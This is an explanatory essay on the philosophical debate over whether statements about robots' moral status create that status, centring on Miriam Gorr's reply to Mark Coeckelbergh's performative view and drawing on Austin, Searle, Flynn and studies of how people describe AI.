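# Is moral status done with words? Gorr, Coeckelbergh and Llorca Albareda on language and relations

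## What does the article ask, and what must a reader know to follow it?

*Is Moral Status Done with Words?* is a moral philosophy article by Miriam Gorr of TU Dresden about what people are doing when they say that a human being, an animal or a robot matters morally. It was published in *Ethics and Information Technology* (volume 26, article 10) on 6 February 2024 and replies to Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna. Coeckelbergh had argued in 2023 that such statements help to create the moral status they seem to describe, a position known as the performative view. Joan Llorca Albareda's *Anthropological Crisis or Crisis in Moral Status*, published in *Philosophy & Technology* on 18 January 2024, makes a separate case against purely relational accounts of the moral status of AI.

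Gorr's answer to the title question is no. Gorr holds that people who say a cat has moral status are making a claim that can be correct or mistaken, and that saying it does not make it true. Gorr (2022) had already criticised the philosophers Coeckelbergh, Danaher and Sparrow, in the talk *How We Respond to Robots and Whether It Matters Morally*, for basing moral status on human responses to robots rather than on the robots' capacities. The 2024 article adds a focus on language. Its title plays on J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the book that started the theory of speech acts, so a reader needs to know some of that theory as well as some ethics.

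### Moral status

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives a similar definition, with "moral standing" and "moral considerability" as other names for the same thing. An agent gives an entity moral consideration by taking its moral status into account when deciding how to act.

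The words "for its own sake" matter most in the definition of moral status. In an example from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, which appears in *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative*, a friend minds your house while you are on holiday, sells your kitchen appliances and disappears. The friend has wronged you but not the stove, because the stove doesn't matter morally for its own sake.

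An adult human being is a clear case of something with moral status. Someone who kills her for gain wrongs her, not only the relatives who will miss her. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, gives the example of someone who torments a cat for fun. The harm to the cat is enough to make this wrong, whether or not the cat has an owner who minds. DeGrazia concludes that people have obligations about how they treat the cat, and that they have them because of the cat's own interests.

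Robots are a harder case. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) describes elderly people who stroke, cuddle and talk to Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal, and make sure it does not fall. If a visitor smashed Paro out of spite, the visitor would certainly wrong its owner. To ask whether Paro has moral status is to ask whether the visitor would also wrong Paro, or only the owner, as with the stove.

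There can be good reasons to treat something well even if it has no moral status. Kant thought that people should not be cruel to animals because it might lead them to be cruel to human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reason is for the sake of other beings, so it gives the animal no moral status. The same entry distinguishes moral status from special ties. A parent has at least two reasons not to kill his child, one that comes from the child's moral status and binds every moral agent, and another that comes from being the child's parent and binds only him. On this usual understanding, a relationship can add to what someone owes an entity without being the source of its moral status. Gorr is replying to writers who give relationships a much larger role in moral status.

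### Properties and relations

The traditional explanation of why the cat has moral status and the stove does not points to something about the cat. On the properties approach, an entity has moral status because of a property it possesses, such as sentience or rationality. Coeckelbergh coined the label, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, lay out the reasoning in three lines:

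1. Having property P is enough to give something moral status S.
2. Entity E has P.
3. So E has S.

If P is sentience and E is a cat, anyone who accepts the premises must accept that the cat has moral status. But the argument can only show that an entity has moral status, not that it lacks it. To exclude a robot, one must add that P is necessary for moral status. DeGrazia argues that sentience, which he defines as the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences, is both sufficient and necessary. A sentient being's life can go well or badly from its own point of view, which is enough to give it interests. A car needs oil to run properly, but it cannot care whether it runs, so it has no interests and no one can act for its "sake". On this account, a robot would have moral status if it really were frustrated at getting a child to school late, but merely behaving as if it were frustrated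 would not be enough.

Gunkel, a philosopher at Northern Illinois University, and Coeckelbergh raise two doubts about reasoning of this kind. The first is about which property confers moral status. In animal ethics, Tom Regan chose being the subject of a life and Peter Singer chose the capacity to suffer, and Coeckelbergh says there is no "Book of Values" in which to look up who was right. The second is about how anyone could know that an entity has the property. Nobody can directly observe another being's capacity to suffer, and DeGrazia admits that the difficulty is worse with robots. Crabs and lobsters share an evolutionary history with human beings, but a robot did not evolve by natural selection and, unless it incorporates neural tissue, has no nervous system to compare with ours.

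I think a properties theorist can fairly reply that these doubts do less damage than they may seem to, because a fact can be hard to discover and still be a fact. DeGrazia responds to not knowing whether a robot is sentient by calling for better tests. A moral realist, someone who believes that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone says or accepts, can likewise grant that people may be wrong about robots for a long time. Coeckelbergh also concedes, later in the same article, that the sceptical argument sets the bar at absolute certainty and that the bar need not be that high. So the doubts are a reason to look at other accounts of moral status, but they do not refute this one.

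On the relational approach, moral status arises from how entities relate to one another and are treated, not from properties established beforehand. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reverse the order of the three-line argument. They hold that people meet a creature within some relationship and respond to it as something that matters or does not, and afterwards they "find" in it the properties, such as sentience, that justify the response. Properties still have a place in this account, but as an outcome of social life rather than its starting point. To judge the moral status of a particular Paro, one would therefore have to know its place in the nursing home, its history with the person who holds it, and how the people around them regard the two.

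Part of this is a plausible claim about psychology, since people who own robot pets usually know the pets are machines and cuddle them anyway. Much of the later dispute depends on the separate question of whether the order in which people reach their judgements is evidence of which judgements are right.

Language matters here because it helps shape a relationship before anyone reflects on it. In Coeckelbergh's account, a person who calls a robot "it" or "the machine" has already taken a different moral stance towards it from someone who calls it "he" or "a companion". This doesn't yet show that words help to make moral status, since they might influence how people see a robot without affecting what people owe it. For that stronger claim, Coeckelbergh needed a theory on which saying something can create a fact.

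### Speech acts

A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as promising, ordering or marrying. The idea comes from lectures that Austin gave at Harvard in 1955. Austin complained that philosophers had assumed for too long that statements only describe how things are, truly or falsely. His counterexamples include "I do", said by a bride or groom at a wedding, "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*", said by the person who breaks the bottle against it, and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow." These sentences have the grammar of ordinary statements, but the speakers use them to marry, name a ship or make a bet. "I am not reporting on a marriage", Austin writes of the first, "I am indulging in it." He called such utterances performatives.

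Saying the words is rarely enough to perform the act. The circumstances must also be right, and often other people have to do their part. Only the person appointed to name a ship can name it, and a bet isn't made until somebody accepts it. If the groom already has a wife, his "I do" fails, but Austin notes that we call it void rather than false. Somebody who says it is raining when it is dry, by contrast, has still made an assertion, but a false one. This difference gives a rough test for any puzzling sentence. If a person says "Robots have moral status" and something seems wrong, we can ask whether the speaker got the facts wrong or lacked the standing to give robots that status.

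Grammar can't settle whether a sentence about moral status is a performative or a statement, because performatives often look like statements. Knowing that the speaker is performing an act doesn't settle it either, since stating is also an act, as Austin remarks towards the end of the lectures. Gorr can therefore agree with Coeckelbergh that talk about moral status is a form of action, but they disagree about which act it is.

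John Searle, an American philosopher and a student of Austin's, supplied the classification that both of them use. His *Human Social Reality and Language* separates the content of a speech act from its force. "You will leave the room" can be a prediction or an order. The content is the same, but the words are meant to relate to the world differently. An assertion has to fit the world, so "The cat is on the mat" is true if the cat is there and false if she is not. With an order, the hearer must change something in the world to make it fit the words.

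A declaration combines the two. It is a speech act that, if it succeeds, makes its own content true. When the person chairing a meeting announces "The meeting is adjourned", it is adjourned because she has represented it as adjourned. "You're fired" works in the same way when it comes from someone with the power to fire. One of Searle's examples is the statement on American banknotes that the note is legal tender. The officials who put it there were making the note legal tender, although the sentence reads like a report of an existing fact.

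Searle's favourite example of an institutional fact, a fact that exists because people collectively accept it, is the banknote. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) asks what makes the piece of paper in his hand a twenty-dollar bill. A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but paper can buy groceries only because people accept it as money. He gives the general form as "X counts as Y in context C", where X is here the piece of paper, Y is a twenty-dollar bill, and C is the United States with its treasury and its laws. Because the paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill, whoever holds it can pay with it, and others have duties with regard to it. Searle also imagines a village wall that crumbles until only a line of stones is left. If the villagers go on accepting that they must not cross, the stones still keep them from crossing, as the wall did, but only through that shared acceptance.

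Institutional facts depend on people's attitudes, but not on any one person's opinion. A customer who decides that twenty-dollar bills are worthless is mistaken, because other people still accept them. Anyone who wants to treat moral status as an institutional fact will rely on this point, since it allows individuals to be wrong about moral status. It does not obviously allow everyone to be wrong at once. If a whole society stopped accepting the bills, they would no longer be money, so the society would not be mistaken in treating them as worthless.

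Searle claims that declarations, or representations with the same logical structure, create all institutional facts and keep them in existence. To include every case, he stretches the notion of a declaration considerably. A group might fall into the habit of saying that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, and in time Sally becomes the boss, although nobody ever declared her the boss and no rule existed for appointing one. Searle still counts this as a representation with the structure of a declaration, because the group has represented Sally as having the position by treating her as having it. A stricter reader might say that the group's acceptance made Sally the boss without any declaration.

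Searle himself applies the theory to human rights. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he argues that they are a status of the same general kind as money or property, though unusual in that simply being human is enough to qualify. But he does not think that collective acceptance justifies them. He says that justifying them requires a theory of human nature and a theory of what is valuable. His case for a right to free speech, for instance, starts from the idea that human beings by nature perform speech acts, and that it is good for them to do so freely.

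## How could words create moral status?

Coeckelbergh came to the performative view gradually. For about a decade before 2023, he defended a more modest claim, that people can ascribe moral status to something only through a language that already affects how that thing appears to them. In their summary, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh list language, along with social relations and technology, among the "conditions of possibility" for ascribing moral status.

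In a 2011 paper, Coeckelbergh examined how people move from talking about robots to talking to them. In one of his examples, from Sherry Turkle's research, a nursing-home resident told a robotic doll "I love you" and asked whether it felt the same. On Coeckelbergh's reading, saying "you" to the doll helps to turn it into a "quasi-other", something a person meets as more than a tool and comes to expect something from. The resident is not simply reporting a relationship that already exists. The paper drew six commentaries, and in *Response*, Coeckelbergh (2022) discussed whether to keep the notion of a quasi-other, given how dangerously vague it is.

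In the same paper, Coeckelbergh wrote that a human being and a robot could be declared married, but that the declaration would be empty unless people already experienced the two as partners. He thought the same about robot rights, so he found Searle's talk of declarations misleading, though in 2023 he made declarations central to his account.

### Austin, Searle and Butler

Austin distinguished the illocutionary act, which a speaker performs in saying something (such as warning), from the perlocutionary effect, which the speaker brings about by saying it (such as alarm). Coeckelbergh applies the distinction to the sentence "Refugees have human rights". People who say this usually want to protect refugees and get others to respect their rights, so they are doing more than passing on information.

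That much is hard to deny, and Coeckelbergh accepts that a moral realist can agree. Someone who shouts "The ice is thin!" wants to keep skaters off the pond, but the shout has no effect on the ice.

Coeckelbergh uses Searle's theory of institutional facts to explain how words could affect moral status itself. He suggests that people create moral status through "moral status declarations". His main example is human rights. Written declarations and the ceremonies around them made it a social fact that all human beings have these rights, and afterwards anyone could appeal to that fact. Similarly, he says there used to be no framework for thinking about the rights of a river, and people had to build one by speaking and acting as if rivers could have rights.

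Searle thought that human rights need a justification beyond collective acceptance, so Coeckelbergh takes the theory further than Searle did. It is also unclear what people created in the river example. A parliament can give a river legal rights, but that may not make it possible to wrong the river, as opposed to the people who live beside it.

The third part of the account comes from the American philosopher Judith Butler, who argued in 1988 that people produce gender by repeatedly speaking and moving in certain ways, rather than expressing a fixed identity. Coeckelbergh takes from this that acts other than speech can help to create moral status, and that people have to repeat them. A declaration of human rights, for example, achieves little if officials ignore it whenever a refugee arrives at the border. Butler also holds that such performances partly make the performers who they are, whereas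 Searle treats speakers as more or less separate from the facts they create.

Coeckelbergh concludes that if nobody speaks or acts for animals in the situations where people abuse them, the animals' moral status means very little. This could mean that the animals have a moral status that does them no good because everyone ignores it, or that they have none until somebody acts as if they did. The two readings have very different consequences for whether the abuser wrongs the animal, and Coeckelbergh separates them by distinguishing a strong and a weak version of his view.

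### The strong and the weak version

On the strong version, moral status consists entirely of social facts that people create by speaking and acting. Coeckelbergh associates this position with Nietzsche and perhaps with pragmatism, and says that it does not separate the moral from the social. On the weak version, the theory only describes how people establish moral status in a society. Whether an entity really has moral status is a separate question, which declarations cannot settle.

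A defender of the weak version can say that torturing a prisoner wronged him even before anyone had declared that all human beings have rights, when no institution recognised the wrong. A defender of the strong version can say that the torture was painful and that people today condemn it, but not that the torturer violated a moral status the prisoner already had, unless people at the time had established that status in some other way.

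Coeckelbergh does not fully commit to either version. He allows that one might combine the weak version with some form of moral realism, but he doubts that the combination is stable. He concludes that, if the performative view is right, words at least help to create moral status. He is firmer about the practical lesson that philosophers and engineers share responsibility for the status their words help to give robots.

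### Experiments on how people describe AI

If the weak version is right, the way people talk about a machine should affect how they treat it. In 2011 Coeckelbergh proposed testing this by introducing a robot to one group as "he" or "she", or by name, and to another group as "it", then watching how each group interacts with it. Two recent studies are similar to this test, although their participants read about AI systems and did not meet any.

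In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of texts about AI but kept the content the same. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including who is responsible when an AI system causes harm and whether humans might lose control of AI. For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of the dangers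 of AI and did change some of their views, so a single reading session was enough to shift opinions. None of the questions asked whether people owe anything to an AI system.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) did ask about moral consideration. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults, they described a fictional assistant called Corion as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Some participants read that Corion had felt "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze came into the room, and others read that it had felt nothing. All participants then rated statements about AIs in general, such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", on a seven-point scale.

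In the largest experiment, with 1,451 participants, describing Corion as sentient raised moral consideration on both measures but explained only about 2% of the variation in answers. Describing Corion as autonomous had a similar or slightly smaller effect. The descriptions had a far larger effect on how much of a mind people thought Corion had, with the sentience description explaining about half of the variation.

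These results fit the properties approach at least as well as they fit Coeckelbergh's. Pauketat and colleagues changed what participants believed about Corion's capacities, and a properties theorist would expect people to give more consideration to a machine that they believe can feel. Hou and colleagues, who changed only the words, found little effect, though on different questions. Coeckelbergh could fairly answer that an hour of reading does not test a theory about repetition, and Hou and colleagues leave open that years of exposure might have an effect. But the experiments bear only on the weak version. Even if changing a pronoun had doubled the consideration people gave to AI, that would show how people come to accept that a machine has moral status, but not whether they are right.

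### From the weak version to the strong

Coeckelbergh thinks that the weak version tends to turn into the strong one. He argues that people have access to moral truth only through language. If people can know about human rights only by talking about them, he asks, why should that talk shape society but not morality? A defender of the weak version can answer that people use language for many purposes, including to say what is true. Politicians may invoke human rights to justify a war, but that doesn't determine whether all humans have those rights. Coeckelbergh replies that a person who says "All humans really have those rights" is also trying to make others respect them. Her statement is therefore a performance too, so he sees no way for the weak version to keep moral truth separate from what people do with words.

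I don't think this argument supports the strong version. People can report a fever only in a language and on a scale that people invented, but the patient's temperature does not depend on the report. Coeckelbergh might say that moral status is different because no instrument can detect it. That may be true, but it is a claim about morality that general facts about language don't establish, so it needs its own defence.

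If people have no access to moral truth, they can't justify the strong version's claim that it doesn't exist. The natural conclusion would be agnosticism. Coeckelbergh considers this option in a Kantian reading of Nietzsche, on which there may be moral truths that people cannot reach directly.

A statement can be true or false even when the speaker wants something from the hearer. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking causes cancer hopes he will stop, but what she says is still true. Coeckelbergh's own example is Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which argued that animals have moral status because they can suffer, and which changed how many readers thought about their food. The book was a political act, but readers who gave up meat because of it presumably did so because they had come to believe what Singer said about animals.

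The argument does show that the weak version is incomplete. Someone who says that moral truth lies beyond our declarations should explain how anyone could find out what it is. Without that explanation, appealing to moral truth won't help settle a disagreement about fish or robots, and Coeckelbergh is right that in those cases people will have to decide together how to speak and act.

### The dispute with Joanna Bryson

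Coeckelbergh tries out the performative view on his own example, the dispute over a robot's citizenship. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Smithsonian Magazine's *Saudi Arabia gives robot citizenship* reports that Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, considered it a stunt and asked how it would affect people to think that "you can have a citizen that you can buy". The decision also angered people in Saudi Arabia. WGBH's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017) reports that Hadeel Shaikh told Reuters it hurt to see a robot with the citizenship that her daughter lacked.

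Coeckelbergh and Parviainen later analysed Sophia's public appearances as political performances in *The political choreography of the Sophia robot* (2020). In November 2021 Bryson attacked the paper on Twitter because it used the term "citizenship" for Sophia rather than "honorary citizenship".

Coeckelbergh takes Bryson to be a moral realist who thinks that anyone who even discusses robot rights is mistaken about what robots are. But he argues that if she were only correcting a mistake, it would be hard to see why the discussion became so heated. In his view, Bryson was also using her words to try to stop academics, companies and governments from talking about robots in a certain way. Coeckelbergh does not object to this. He says that both sides were acting through their words, and that a person who insists that robots are just machines helps to build a world in which people treat them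 that way.

He is surely right that Bryson wanted to change how people talk, but she had never hidden it. She had already argued in *Robots should be slaves* that robots "should not be described as persons", because humanising them dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. The bitterness of the argument proves little, since people also argue bitterly about vaccines, where one side is wrong about the facts.

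Bryson is also probably not the realist Coeckelbergh needs for his example. She has defined a moral patient, roughly a being whose welfare matters morally, as something "a society deems itself responsible for preserving the wellbeing of". On that definition, societies could make robots into moral patients, and Bryson argues that they should choose not to. She would then disagree with Coeckelbergh more about which status to give robots than about whether people confer status.

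The dispute also concerned citizenship, which is clearly an institutional fact. Coeckelbergh notes that the status was political. Saudi Arabia has the authority to decide who its citizens are, and perhaps it did make Sophia one. But we would need a further argument to show that, because of this, switching Sophia off would wrong Sophia.

### Relativism

If people create moral status, they can apparently create it for anything and withhold it from anyone. Müller (2021) raised this objection to the relational approach in *Is it time for robot rights?*, and Coeckelbergh answered it when he set out the performative view. On Müller's reconstruction of the approach, something has moral status if a person feels responsible towards it. He says he likes nice pencils and wants everyone to treat them with care, so pencils would have moral status, which he considers close to absurd.

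Coeckelbergh answers that one person's feelings are not enough. Once people have established moral status together, it is a social fact that binds individuals, as money does. A community's shared understanding also limits what its members can successfully say. Coeckelbergh expects that if somebody announced today that some human beings have no moral status, most people would ignore the claim, because it no longer makes sense to them. He accepts that moral status may vary between cultures, but denies that it varies with individual opinion.

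Gunkel and Coeckelbergh repeat this answer in 2025 and add that "relativism" may be the wrong word. They prefer "ethical pluralism", a term they take from Charles Ess for a middle position in which cultures share some norms but interpret and apply them differently. They also cite Robert Scott, who wrote in 1967 that under relativism a society still has standards, but its members have to establish them together and keep renewing them.

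The appeal to social facts deals with Müller's private fondness for pencils, but he had already extended the example to a whole society of pencil-worshippers. Outsiders should respect their customs, he says, but need not conclude that pencils have moral status, just as nobody should conclude that red-haired women lack it because some society thinks so. Appealing to social facts doesn't help here, because in his example the society's shared view is itself mistaken.

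An enslaved woman may live in a society whose laws, customs and everyday speech all treat her as property. The safeguards Coeckelbergh offers would then all work against her. Her lack of moral status is a social fact that no individual can change at will, and if she says that she matters as much as her owner, her neighbours may think she makes no sense. Coeckelbergh does remark that the majority is not necessarily right. He can easily say this on the weak version, because there is a moral truth for the majority to be wrong about, but it is hard to see what the majority would be getting wrong on the strong version.

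A defender of the strong version might reply that no society is unanimous. The enslaved woman doesn't regard herself as property, and neither do the others enslaved with her, so they may already have established her moral status among themselves. This is historically plausible, and Coeckelbergh rightly stresses that people won many of their rights by protest and struggle. But the two communities have then established conflicting social facts, and we need a reason independent of what either community accepts to say that her owner ought to accept her community's.

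Pluralists face a similar choice. Either the shared norms protect her even where nobody around her accepts them, in which case moral status does not depend entirely on acceptance, or they hold only where people accept them and so don't protect her. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say their approach helps to challenge colonial and patriarchal power, under which some groups decide who counts and exclude the rest. That challenge is most convincing if the excluded people had moral status even while they were excluded.

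Animals are worse off still, because they can't protest in words or declare one another's moral status. Coeckelbergh says they depend on humans to speak and struggle on their behalf. On the strong version, in a society where nobody does so, someone who torments a cat for fun does the cat no wrong.

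## Why does Gorr deny that moral status is declared?

The objection from relativism supposes that declarations could create moral status and complains about the results. Gorr doubts that they could create it, and doubts that people who talk about moral status are making declarations at all. In *Is Moral Status Done with Words?*, she compares the performative view with Searle's theory of institutional facts and finds two claims in it:

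1. To claim that something has moral status is to declare that it has.
2. If the declaration succeeds, it becomes an institutional fact that the thing has moral status.

Gorr argues separately against the claim that moral status is an institutional fact and the claim that everyday remarks about it are declarations, because either could be true without the other. A woman's ownership of a house is an institutional fact, but a neighbour who says "She owns that house" is passing on information, which may be wrong, rather than declaring anything. Someone could likewise hold that moral status is an institutional fact and deny that everyday remarks about it are declarations.

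Gorr's statement that claiming something has moral status is the same as declaring it is a little stronger than what Coeckelbergh usually says. In 2023 he allowed that a sentence about moral status may describe something as well as help to create it.

### Do the declarations succeed?

Gorr presents a dilemma for the idea that declarations establish moral status as an institutional fact. If Coeckelbergh means individual declarations, they are likely to fail because they do not conform to the established conventions of moral discourse. If he wants to explain why whole societies recognise that something has moral status, declarations are both unnecessary and implausible as an explanation.

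Individuals have no procedure for declaring moral status comparable to the one for naming a ship. Suppose a nurse announces, "I hereby declare that Paro has moral status." Nobody appointed her to do this, there is no correct wording, and her colleagues cannot tell whether the announcement took effect. Nobody thinks she could cancel a patient's moral status by announcing that he no longer had it, either.

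Coeckelbergh answers the charge of relativism by saying that people ignore claims about moral status that make no sense to them. This makes things worse for him here, because in many communities it makes no sense to say that a robot has moral status. If declarations work only when they fit what a community already understands, they will fail when somebody tries to win moral status for something new, which is when Coeckelbergh most needs them to work.

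Nearly everyone recognizes that babies matter morally, and nobody had to declare it first. Where this kind of recognition has spread, as it has with animals, people tend to say that they learned something or changed their minds, not that they heard a declaration.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a harder case for Gorr because it plainly changed something. But its preamble refers to "recognition of the inherent dignity" of all people, so its drafters presented themselves as acknowledging a status that people already had. They may have been mistaken, but anyone who claims that they were creating that status should explain why they described themselves as recognizing it.

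Coeckelbergh could appeal to Searle's broad notion of a declaration, on which a group that treats Sally as the boss has in effect declared her the boss. Widespread recognition would then itself be a declaration and would need no separate one to explain it. But this makes the performative view much less interesting, because it reduces a claim about what people do when they speak about moral status to little more than the claim that people recognise what they recognise.

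Butler's idea of repetition helps Coeckelbergh more. The first few people to cross a lawn leave hardly a trace, but a few hundred wear a path that none of them made alone. If moral status arises in this way, it doesn't matter that each declaration fails on its own. Nobody seems to have published this reply to Gorr, but it is a natural one given Coeckelbergh's insistence on repetition, and I think it answers her point about individual declarations.

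This doesn't answer Gorr's point about widespread recognition. Many of the repeated acts will be gestures and habits, such as catching Paro before it falls. If these explain why people come to treat robots as mattering, declarations aren't needed to explain it. Also, when a second person repeats what the first one said, it is often because she believed him, which means he told her something that could be true.

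Coeckelbergh could therefore stop appealing to declarations and still draw on Butler. He would then hold that many kinds of practice create moral status. Gorr's dilemma would no longer apply to him, but the objection from relativism still would.

### Two people disagree about a care robot

Gorr argues that treating claims about moral status as declarations undermines the potential for meaningful moral disagreement. In an invented example, Anna and Ben work in a care home that has a Paro. Anna says that Paro has moral status and that anyone who throws it across the room therefore wrongs it. Ben says that Paro has no moral status.

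Suppose first that both are making declarations. Anna is then trying to give Paro a status and Ben is trying to withhold it, like two managers who tell the same applicant "You're hired" and "You're not." The managers are in conflict, but neither is mistaken about the applicant. To settle the conflict, we would ask which of them has the authority to hire, or whom the rest of the firm will follow. Likewise, if the other staff side with Ben, Anna loses the dispute without having said anything false. When Ben points out that Paro feels nothing, he may win people over, but he hasn't given evidence that what Anna said is false.

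Now suppose they are making assertions. Ben denies what Anna asserts, so they can't both be right, whichever of them the staff support. They can also investigate who is right. Ben can explain that Paro moves and makes sounds because its sensors detect a hand, and that there is no sign that anything is pleasant or unpleasant for it. Anna can ask how he knows, or argue that feeling is not all that matters. If he convinces her, she can say "I was wrong about Paro", which would be an odd thing to say about a declaration that failed.

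Gorr proposes that we interpret claims about moral status as assertions. She holds that this gives a more plausible account of moral status and avoids the problems of the performative view.

The assertion reading also makes sense of private doubt. Anna may know everything that people in the home and the country have said and done about Paro and still wonder whether it has moral status. If moral status were declared, as the adjournment of a meeting is, that knowledge would settle the question.

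Coeckelbergh could reasonably reply, though he does not appear to have done so in print, that people can disagree about a decision as well as about a fact. If Anna wants to hold the staff party in June and Ben wants July, neither is stating a fact about the party, but they can still give each other good reasons. Coeckelbergh says that a society should discuss carefully which words to use about robots, and Anna and Ben could be taking part in that discussion when they disagree about Paro. Ben's point that Paro feels nothing would then be a real reason against giving it moral status.

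This reply restores much of what Gorr says is lost, but it doesn't explain as easily how everybody could discuss the question carefully, agree, and still be wrong about Paro's moral status. If the staff choose July and regret it, they regret it because the date suited them badly. But people who say that slave-owning societies were wrong about the people they enslaved don't mean that slavery suited those societies badly.

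Flynn (2012), in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, draws a similar distinction between kinds of dissent. A boy whose parents expect him to play tee-ball may simply hate it. Someone who finds the bankruptcy laws too lenient thinks that they serve their purpose badly. Neither has to think that a rule is false, and Flynn holds that purely conventional rules can't be false. But the early Christians refused to join in Rome's civic religion because they rejected the beliefs behind it. Flynn argues that this kind of dissent needs a truth claim to dissent from, and that Searle's theory has to make room for such claims. If Anna is the only person in the home who defends Paro, she is a dissenter of this kind, because she is saying that her colleagues are mistaken, not that she would prefer a different rule.

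### Can one sentence assert and declare?

Searle himself described a speech act that is both a declaration and an assertion. When a baseball umpire calls a strike, the pitch counts as a strike for the rest of the game, so the call is a declaration. But the rules define a strike independently of the umpire's decision, and the umpire should call only pitches that meet the definition. The call is therefore also an assertion, and a replay may show that it was wrong. Coeckelbergh could model declarations of moral status on the umpire's call.

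Flynn extends the idea from single calls to whole institutions, starting with how people defend an institutional fact. Barack Obama could command the American army because he was president. He was president because the electoral college had voted for him and he had been sworn in, as the Constitution requires. The Constitution is valid because enough state conventions ratified it, and the Constitution itself sets how many were enough. This defence is circular, so people usually look for support outside the institution. The Declaration of Independence, for example, appeals to "self-evident" truths about human beings and government before it declares the colonies independent.

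Flynn argues that a community holds beliefs of this kind as assertions about something it did not create. But the beliefs also work as declarations, because they give people rights and duties that others recognise. Flynn's examples include natural human rights.

This fits human rights better than the idea of a pure declaration does, but it isn't enough for Coeckelbergh to establish the strong version. If an umpire wrongly calls a strike, the pitch counts as one even though it missed the strike zone. Similarly, a parliament that protects octopuses by law on the ground that they have moral status creates the protection, but it may be wrong about their status. The protection it creates is distinct from the moral status it asserts, as the weak version says. Unlike an umpire, Anna holds no office, and she has no special authority over Paro's status. Even if officials sometimes assert and declare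 at once, it doesn't follow that she does.

Flynn also argues that these institutions depend on people believing the assertion. If too few believe it, people may keep following the rules for a while, but the institution becomes a façade and is likely to change or fall. Flynn's example is Communist Czechoslovakia as the dissident Václav Havel described it, where people had to repeat an ideology they generally knew was false.

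This is awkward for the strong version, because people who came to believe that human rights are only social facts they create might weaken the acceptance on which those facts depend. The strong version could still be true, since a true theory can have bad effects, and Flynn takes no position on whether the beliefs behind any institution are true.

### What would make Anna's claim true?

Even if Anna is making an assertion, it could be about a relationship. "Paro is Mrs Weber's favourite" is an assertion, and it is true because of how Mrs Weber feels about Paro. Anna might similarly be saying that Paro has the right kind of place in the life of the home. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that moral status depends on "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships", which people can be right or wrong about. But in the same passage they also say that it depends on how we decide to respond,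 which sounds more like a declaration. A relationalist who thought moral status depended only on the observable relationships, and not on our decisions, could accept everything Gorr says about language.

The assertion reading doesn't establish moral realism either. J. L. Mackie thought that people who make moral claims are trying to state objective moral truths, but that no such truths exist. Someone with his view could agree with Gorr about what Anna is doing and still think that her claim is false, along with every other claim that something has moral status.

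Gorr therefore needs another argument for the view that moral status depends on capacities. Part of it is in her earlier paper on human responses to robots, where she argues that Danaher, Coeckelbergh and Sparrow all hold response-dependent accounts of moral status. A feature is response-dependent if whether something has it depends on how people respond. Being funny is a plausible example, since a joke that could never amuse anybody isn't funny. Gorr finds three major problems with such accounts and concludes that they face more problems than the capacity-based approach does.

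A response-dependent account need not be performative. Declaring a joke funny doesn't make it funny, and a comedian who thinks a joke is funny may be wrong. Response-dependent accounts can therefore accept that claims about moral status are assertions, so Gorr's criticism of these accounts matters to her wider case.

I think the hardest question for these accounts is whose responses count. If people's actual responses count, the enslaved woman may again have no moral status. If the responses that count are those people would have if they were well informed and unprejudiced, she has it, but we can then ask what they would be responding to. The obvious answer is facts about her, namely that she can suffer and has a life of her own to lead.

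The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, makes a related point. He grants that people don't usually identify someone's properties before deciding how to treat them, but he thinks that properties, especially mental ones, still help to determine which treatment is appropriate. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties. On their account, people respond first and then find properties that justify the response. That may be how people behave, but Nyholm was asking which treatment is appropriate, and a justification can be good even if people find it afterwards.

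Gorr's own account is based on interests. According to TU Dresden's *Miriam Gorr // The moral status of robots*, a description of her doctoral project, she argues for the capacity-based view and compares robots with animals to find ways of detecting morally relevant capacities in machines. She defended her thesis, *Considering The Interests of Intelligent Machines*, in July 2025. She has since moved to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), where her staff profile, *Miriam Gorr*, describes the work as an interest-based framework for determining the moral status of intelligent machines.

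On an interest-based view, Anna has a strong case if being thrown across the room is bad for Paro itself. The comparison with animals gives her and Ben only limited support. People infer that a dog is in pain partly from its whimpering, which nobody designed. Paro's behaviour is much weaker evidence because engineers designed it to respond to touch. A good test for machines would have to cover both the behaviour and what produces it.

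Even a perfect test might not end the argument. Anna could accept that Paro has no interests and still say that it has moral status because of its place in the residents' lives. She and Ben would then agree about Paro's interests but disagree about whether only beings with interests have moral status. On Gorr's reading they would still be making assertions, but nothing they could learn about Paro would show who is right. Coeckelbergh's question about how anyone comes to know moral truths is still a good one here, and Gorr's reading alone does not answer it.

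Gorr's article has received little published response. The PhilArchive entry for *Is Moral Status Done with Words?* lists no works that cite it, and Coeckelbergh does not appear to have replied. In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer two common criticisms of the relational approach, that it leads to relativism and that it depends on properties after all. The six critics they name do not include Gorr.

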